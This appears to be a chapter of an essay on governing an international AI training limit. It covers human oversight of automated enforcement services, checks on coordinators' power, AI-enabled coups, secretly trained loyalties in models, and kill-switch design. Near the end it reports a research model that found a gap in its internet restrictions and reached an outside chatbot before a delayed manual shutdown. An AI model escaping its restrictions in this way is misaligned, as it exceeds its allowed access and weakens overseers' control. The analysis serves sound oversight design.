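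Steiner assumes that the people in power would run this state, but the alarm figures suggest that they would run little of it. With two million computers to watch instead of 2,000 sites, the same 1% error rate produces 7.3 million false alarms a year, which would take about 23,000 inspectors to check. Triage would reduce these to 73,000, enough work for about 230 inspectors, but officials would then see only one case in a hundred, and software would make almost every decision about whom to suspect. If officials kept all these decisions themselves, they would hold enormous power over everyone else, and a designer would have to ask whether anybody should trust them with it.

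### Signs that approval has become a formality

Time is the easiest sign to measure. If the enforcement-support service drafts 400 customs notices a day and one official signs them all in a seven-hour day, she has 63 seconds for each. If checking a notice properly against the council's plan takes ten minutes, the job needs ten officials. The inspectorate has three options that are better than having her sign notices without properly checking them. It can hire the officials, send fewer notices, or have her approve one order with a list of 400 companies attached and check a random 40 of them. Checking 40 takes most of a day and leaves the other 360 unchecked.

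A low rejection rate may mean that an official is careless or that the service's drafts are very good. Requiring her to reject more would only make her turn down harmless ones. The inspectorate can find out which explanation is right by mixing in orders with deliberate faults and having a colleague intercept any she signs. If two officials each reject 2% of genuine orders, but one stops 18 of 20 faulty orders and the other stops two, only the first is really deciding anything. The test should also include correct warnings that look inconvenient, because the commanders in CNN's account failed by dismissing warnings, and a test of faulty orders alone wouldn't reveal this. Testing takes some of the officials' time and probably loses some of their goodwill, and somebody may dismiss a real problem as another test.

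Auditors can also ask people to explain their choices. A week after a vote, a council member should be able to say, without looking at the service's summary, why she preferred one plan to the next best and what would have changed her mind. If she can only repeat the summary, she has approved the plan without judging it. It might help to have members write down a provisional choice before they see how the services rank the plans, though this would add perhaps a day to each decision, and some members would stick to a bad first idea out of pride.

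Officials will gradually lose the ability to give such explanations if they never do the work themselves. The inspectors could investigate seven of the 73 remaining alarms each year without the investigation service. Each case would take them 30 hours instead of six, which adds only 168 hours a year. They would also make some mistakes that the service would have avoided, so the service should review all seven cases afterwards.

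Emergencies allow no time for any of this, so the best protection is to make the automatic response expire. If inspectors cut off a data centre under a standing order, the connection could come back after 48 hours unless the council voted to extend the cut. Extending it would then take a real decision, because doing nothing would not count as approval. The drawbacks are that an innocent company might lose two days of business, for which the members should compensate it, and that a guilty one might be reconnected because the council couldn't agree.

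## Judging and limiting the power the coordinators hold

The safeguards that keep officials in charge of the services don't stop those officials from abusing their power. An official who reads every customs notice carefully can still use the notices to ruin a political opponent. The agency test may well miss this, so a judge also has to apply the control test, which has five questions.

### Five questions about control

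Suppose the inspectorate orders the owner of a data centre to shut it down. Can she refuse, and what happens to her if she does? Can she appeal to someone whom the coordinators neither appoint nor pay? Can the people affected replace the coordinators without the coordinators' consent? Can they leave the arrangement without losing more than they could bear? If the order was a mistake, can anyone undo its effects?

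Anyone judging the coordinators' power should ask who can check it, how long that would take and what they would lose by trying. For example, an appeal that takes 90 days doesn't help a company that will be bankrupt in 30, and a right to leave is little use to a country that would lose all its advanced chips by leaving.

Nobody can enforce a limit and also answer yes to every question, because there would be no limit if owners could refuse without consequences. Tax offices don't let people refuse either, but taxpayers can appeal, vote for another government or move abroad. Control becomes sovereign-like when people lose those options as well. The table shows how the training limit might fare under three kinds of coordinator.

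| Question | One company | One state | A group of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse? | Rivals can, unless the company uses force | Domestic firms can't, strong foreign states can | Members can argue and vote, outsiders face pressure |
| Appeal? | To courts in the company's home country | Citizens can, foreigners mostly can't | Yes, if the treaty creates an independent tribunal |
| Replace? | Only the board or the owners can | Voters can, foreigners can't | Governments can replace their delegates |
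| Leave? | Customers can, rivals under surveillance can't | Moving abroad doesn't help if enforcement is worldwide | Members can, after giving notice |
| Undo? | Only if the company agrees to | Courts can order compensation at home | Members can restore chips and power, but not lost time |

A company would do worst, because its rivals have no vote on its board and outsiders may not know enough about its conduct to complain. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The programme OpenAI announced in November gives four organizations much less, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could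 read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. But even with complete access, evaluators could only help other people overturn an order or dismiss a director, not do so themselves.

A democratic state treats its own citizens much better, since they can sue and vote. But if the United States enforced the limit worldwide, about 24 of every 25 people subject to it would live in other countries.

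Giving control to a group of states may not spread power widely, because many more governments can sign a treaty than control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted for MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a training limit in detail. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a fifth of what OpenAI's openly available model gpt-oss-120B took, and would require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The agreement would also restrict some research on algorithms. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern all this.

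Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, and they expect other powerful states to join it later. They admit that the agreement creates some ways for authoritarian rule to arise, but they think the current race creates more. The two founders could probably answer most of the five questions to their own satisfaction, because each verifies the other independently and neither can easily coerce the other. For a small country, having two rulers may be little different from having one, because it would have to obey a council on which it had no seat and might face economic sanctions if it stayed out of the agreement.

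The hardest question for any version of the limit is whether and how members can leave. A member that can leave at any time could do so to train a dangerous system, but members that can never leave have joined a world government for computing. The treaty could let a state give up its council seat and its duty to fund the inspectorate after a year's notice, while chips it had bought as a member stayed under inspection. Continued inspection would be a condition of sale, which is much easier to accept before buying the chips than afterwards.

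### Bostrom's vulnerable world

A more fundamental objection is that any intervention strong enough to work must fail the control test. Stopping every dangerous project requires the power to find hidden projects and overpower those that resist. Anyone who had that power everywhere could also find and overpower critics, so appeals and votes would last only as long as whoever held it tolerated them.

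Bostrom's 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis gives the fullest reason to think the world may need such power anyway. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far nobody has drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary widely and include destructive ones.

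Bostrom's best-known example supposes that anyone could build a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. One in a million is 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, so police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" that might do better. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers intervene when someone starts preparing an attack. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's income. A single country that refused to take part could shelter attackers, so the world would also need an institution able to compel states to participate.

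Bostrom treats the hypothesis as one reason to build this, to be weighed against others, and doesn't conclude that anyone should. He notes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that one bad ideology could permanently capture a world government. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

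How far the argument applies to AI depends on how many people can build a dangerous system. Suppose only 20 organizations can afford a dangerous training run, and each has a 5% chance of attempting one each year. That makes one attempt a year on average, and inspectors who caught 95% of attempts would miss one every 20 years. If better algorithms let 20,000 organizations afford such runs, the same inspectors would miss 50 a year. So inspectors can do without a panopticon while dangerous training is expensive, but the case for one grows as the price falls. Surveillance is only half of the objection, though, because even with just 20 organizations to watch, one of them may belong to a nuclear-armed state.

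Bostrom also points out that the warning before a catastrophe might be as short as a week, which is too little time to build a reliable surveillance system. He considers building the system early and leaving most of it unused. This would work only if everyone who later controlled the system showed the same restraint, and he concedes that building it early could make oppression more likely.

### Power that is narrow, divided or defensive

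Bostrom's argument supports only enough power to prevent acts that a very large majority strongly condemns and to settle interstate disputes that could destroy civilization. A government could accept both powers and still set its own taxes and school curriculum.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, would narrow the task further. He objects that Bostrom treats invention almost as a matter of luck, and proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, much like the technology trees in strategy games, so that people can identify the dangerous ones, Bostrom's "black balls", and avoid developing them. With such a map, inspectors could watch only a few dangerous branches. Advanced chips are a convenient branch to watch because they are expensive and few factories make them. But like the forecasting service, the map would miss a completely new way to train AI.

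Power granted for one narrow purpose can also be used for others. An inspectorate that can cut off a data centre's electricity can probably cut off a newspaper's. The treaty can forbid that, but it would be safer to give the inspectors tools that have few other uses. They could count chips and stop chip deliveries without access to the power grid. They would then need a national government's help to stop a run already under way, which would be slower but would give that government a chance to refuse.

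Harsh enforcement may create some of the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, named for a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after a totalitarian movement has killed her father and persecuted her. The example is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how common the effect is. But if surveillance doubled the number of people who wanted to destroy civilization, the police would have to halve the share they missed to keep the number they missed from rising.

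The treaty could also limit the coordinators to defence, as Drexler wants for his security services. Under the training limit, this would mostly mean refusing to sell chips to a violator, or locking chips already sold, while leaving its territory alone. This is clearly better than missiles, but it may not feel defensive to a country whose hospitals and banks run on those chips, because whoever can lock them can demand almost anything. The coordinators' power therefore grows with everyone's dependence on AI, even if the treaty never changes.

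### Obedient services and coups

Rulers have always needed other people to draft and carry out their orders, and anyone asked to help with an illegal order may refuse or warn a journalist. Governments have also needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service, which gave them a reason to treat citizens tolerably. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without this cooperation.

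Suppose the head of the inspectorate wants to close the data centres of an opposition party, and the order has to pass through 20 officials. If each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the probability that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If services that follow instructions take over the work of 18 of them, only two people can refuse, and the probability rises to 0.9^2, or 81%. Real officials influence one another, and a determined leader can replace those who refuse, so the true numbers would differ. But replacing officials with such services clearly makes the order more likely to go through. This is a problem for Drexler's model, because a service that does its task and nothing else would carry out the leader's order. Making the services safer in the usual sense would not correct this.

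Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about AI workers that are openly loyal to a leader, loyalties secretly trained into a system, and small groups with exclusive access to the strongest AI. All three problems could arise under the training limit. The enforcement-support service drafts orders for whoever controls the official accounts. If all eight services run on one model, a developer who hid a loyalty in that model would have hidden it in every service. And if the members exempted their own response planner from the limit, the council would have a more capable planner than anyone who might want to oppose it.

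Developers could train services to refuse orders that would help someone seize power. This would restore some of the protection lost when services replace officials who could have refused, but the service then has to judge whether an order is legitimate, which the two sides of a coup often disagree about. A service that acts on its own view of the constitution is also beginning to look like a sovereign. A reasonable compromise is to let it only withhold its work and alert a court, since a wrong refusal causes some delay and people can still do the job by hand. In clear cases, ordinary software can do better than a service's judgment by rejecting any order that doesn't carry the signatures of several separate bodies.

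### Three signatures out of five

Suppose five bodies share the authority to cut off a data centre: the council, a court, the auditors, a panel of scientists and an assembly of smaller states. Each has a 10% chance of being captured, meaning controlled by somebody who wants to misuse the power, and a separate 10% chance of being unavailable in a real emergency. The designer has to decide how many of the five must approve a cutoff.

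If an order needs three signatures, captured bodies can issue one when at least three of the five have fallen. With independent risks, the probability is

10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2 + 5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 ≈ 0.0086,

or 0.86%. The members fail to act in an emergency when at least three bodies are unavailable, which has the same probability. The other rules trade one failure against the other.

| Signatures needed | Captured bodies can issue an order | Missing bodies block an order |
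|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all five lowers the chance of capture to one in 100,000, but it also blocks action in 41% of emergencies. An intervention that fails that often won't end the acute risk period.

These figures assume that captured bodies only try to issue bad orders, but they might also refuse good ones to shield a violator. Each body would then have a 19% chance (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) of failing to sign a good order because it is captured, unavailable or both. Under the three-signature rule, the chance that at least three fail to sign rises from 0.86% to about 5.1%.

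Correlation does more damage, as it did with the five checkers that shared a blind spot. Suppose each body still has a 10% chance of capture, but half of that chance comes from one event that would capture all five at once, such as a single party winning power in the countries that appoint them. The chance that at least three are captured is then about 5.1%, six times as high as before. Requiring all five signatures lowers this only to 5.0% and still blocks action 41% of the time.

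The services could be the common cause. If all five bodies learn about a supposed violation from the same investigation service, somebody who controls that service doesn't need to capture any of them, because they will sign in good faith. The court and the auditors should therefore have their own inspectors and at least one source of evidence that the council can't edit. Different countries should appoint and pay the bodies, whose terms should end in different years. None of this makes the risks fully independent, so a designer shouldn't take a figure like one in 100,000 seriously.

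### The multi-sovereign deterrence proposal

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, describes how to divide enforcement in more detail than most proposals do. It builds on the idea of mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each great power would sabotage a rival's AI project to keep that rival from achieving dominance. The proposal would formalize these threats through a new international organization, which would gather most of the world's advanced chips in a few monitored sites, develop AI there, and supervise how everyone used it.

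The organization could punish a violator by cutting off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing in general. Stronger penalties would need more votes. Member states would also hold remote off-switches, and a minority of them could use these against a dangerous project even if the organization did nothing. The proposed threshold is about 30%, though it could be set higher. In extreme cases a state could bomb a site by itself, so the sites would be far from cities.

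The low 30% threshold makes a shutdown easy to trigger without making abuse very likely, provided that members' choices are independent. Suppose there are 20 members, and in a real emergency each has a 50% chance of supporting a shutdown. A majority rule needs 11 votes and fails about 59% of the time, while a 30% rule needs six and fails about 2% of the time. If each member also has a 10% chance of being controlled by someone who wants to misuse the switch, the chance that at least six are is about 1.1%. In practice, though, allies vote together, and six allied states could threaten to turn off everyone else's computing until they got what they wanted.

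The coalition's size also matters, because the proposal allows it to start with only a few countries, perhaps just Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. With three members, a 30% rule would let any one of them switch the power off. It would be sensible to require a minimum number of votes as well as a percentage, and a larger vote to keep the power off for more than a few days.

On the five questions, the design does fairly well inside the organization. Members appoint its leaders for fixed terms, a parliament can dismiss the executive, and a sufficiently large minority of states can pause AI development against the organization's wishes. The design does badly for states that want to leave. A state that withdrew and kept its chips could have them switched off or, as a last resort, be hit by missile strikes. Missile strikes are also supposed to be the ultimate check on a captured organization,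 because states can launch them without its permission. But only countries with good missiles have this check, and they could also use it for bad reasons.

The organization would also be worth capturing because it would own most of the advanced chips and run the strongest models, whereas an inspectorate that only forbids large training runs needs competent AI but not the best in the world. Anyone who took over the organization would have a large advantage over every state that might resist. To prevent this, the proposal would restrict the organization's own use of AI to a few purposes, such as making AI safe and improving defences. Those purposes are broad, and "improving defences" could cover most of what an army does.

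Reaching this arrangement may be the most dangerous part. The author wants European states to announce in advance, in deliberately ambiguous terms, what kinds of AI development would provoke them, with responses escalating from market restrictions and cyberattacks to missiles. The aim is to frighten governments and the public into cooperating early. But a frightened government might instead hide its computers and move them underground, which would make inspection and off-switches less useful. The author admits being unsure whether the approach does more good than harm. The voting rules are worth borrowing for an agreed training limit, where they don't depend on the threats.

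### Bounded tasks without an end

The detection service has six hours to make its list. If the inspectorate orders a new list as soon as the last one is done, the service performs 1,460 tasks a year. Each task is bounded, but together they amount to continuous surveillance. The same is true of the whole intervention, because keeping the world safe is never finished in the way a translation is. Scher and colleagues expect their halt to last until researchers have solved the alignment problem, which could take decades.

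The risk of capture also accumulates the longer the coordinators hold power. If the 0.86% chance of capture under the three-signature rule is a yearly risk, and each year is independent, the total risk is about 8% over ten years and 35% over fifty. A captor may never give control back, so a power that seems acceptable for a decade can be unacceptable permanently.

The simplest remedy is an expiry date. The treaty ends after ten years unless the members renew it, so the coordinators have to ask for their power again. Its effect depends on the renewal rule. Suppose that each of 20 members has a 95% chance of voting to renew, independently of the others. If renewal must be unanimous, the treaty has a 64% chance of lapsing, and any single member can demand favours for its vote. If two-thirds is enough, the chance of lapsing is about one in 30,000, and the expiry date hardly restrains the coordinators.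 Separate expiry dates for different powers would work better. The chip registry could continue for ten years, while the right to search buildings without notice ended every year unless a two-thirds vote renewed it. A lapse would then remove the powers most open to abuse and leave the chip registry in place.

The coordinators could also hand over power in stages. Under the multi-sovereign proposal, the organization starts with strong executive powers, returns computing to the states as trust and verification improve, and ends up mainly as a monitor. Its model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952, about two years after France proposed it. That speed is encouraging, but the Community is a more doubtful example of how such a body ends, because other European institutions took over its functions even though its treaty expired after 50 years. Europeans had elections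 and courts throughout, so this did them little harm. For the training limit, a designer should write the conditions for each stage in advance and let an outside court decide whether they have been met, since people who hold power usually think it is too early to give it up.

Davidad sees his Open Agency Architecture as a stopgap. He would prefer AI that people could trust as they trust a good person, but fears that nobody will achieve this before someone builds AGI. So he wants a system that prevents catastrophe in the meantime, which he calls a compromise forced by short timelines. This gives the intervention an endpoint, which "keep the world safe" lacks. But reaching that endpoint depends on research, and nobody knows when or whether the research will succeed. If researchers haven't solved the problem after 40 years, the stopgap will have become the way the world is governed. The intervention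 should therefore also have an expiry date, even if the members expect to renew it.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

The members could also keep the ability to stop the services at any time. OpenAI has built something similar for its own research. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system in which each research job has an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the number to the software that runs the model, and this software checks whether the job still has permission. If someone has withdrawn permission, the job gets no more output. A withdrawal can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI is working to remove this delay.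 If the central system breaks down, every request fails.

This is good design because the job doesn't have to cooperate in its own shutdown, so an agent gains nothing by tampering with its own program. A breakdown also stops the model from responding, which is the safe state for a research model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the rest of the job may continue to run without the model, and that OpenAI has published no independent test results or figures on how often it has used the system or stopped a job by mistake.

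The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop a run. In September a research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitor raised an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected. People were confused about whether it should have stopped, and somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, adds that the company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The new system would have helped because it carries out a stop reliably, but it would have helped much less if the reviewer had still taken two hours to decide whether to order one.

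OpenAI can stop quickly because it owns the computers and loses little more than research time. OpenAI alone controls this halt, so the halt guards against the company's models but not against the company itself. Under the training limit, the auditors and the court should each be able to stop the services without the council's agreement, but neither should be able to restart them alone.

### When switching off reopens the risk

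The treaty members can't safely switch off the detection and investigation services, because a violator could then start training undetected. The coordinators can therefore resist any attempt to limit their power by saying that the world will end if anyone turns the services off. This claim is hard to dismiss because it could be true.

The members can reduce the danger by separating monitoring from the mechanism that locks the chips. Chips could need a new permit every month to take part in a large run, so that if the services stopped issuing permits, large runs would stop too. This copies the way OpenAI's system fails. A stoppage would harm lawful AI research and any hospital that depended on a large run, which would give everybody a reason to repair the inspectorate quickly. The permits wouldn't affect smuggled chips or chips made outside the treaty.

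How long the members can safely leave the services off depends on how long a dangerous training run takes. In the earlier example, the services and officials needed up to 20.75 days to deal with a case, and a violator needed about 90 days to train. The members could therefore switch everything off for up to 69 days and still catch a run that began on the first day. If better algorithms cut the run to 30 days, they would have only nine. This safe period shrinks every year unless enforcement gets faster, which would leave less time for appeals.

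Ending the limit altogether is riskier than pausing it. Suppose a dangerous run costs $1 billion when the members sign, and better algorithms halve the cost every year. After ten years it costs about $1 million. If the treaty lapsed then, thousands of organizations could afford such a run, compared with only a handful at the beginning. Restrictions on research, like those in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would slow the fall in cost but give the coordinators some power over what scientists may study. The members need to use the ten years to build defences that will still work after the limit ends, because without them each renewal will be harder to refuse than the last.

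The members should also practise switching the services off. Once a year, on a date known only to the court and the auditors, they could shut down all eight for a week and let inspectors work from meters, chip counts and site visits. The inspectors would miss some things, and the exercise would cost money. But if they can't manage for a week, the members have already lost the power to switch the services off, and it would be better to find that out in an exercise than in a dispute with the council.
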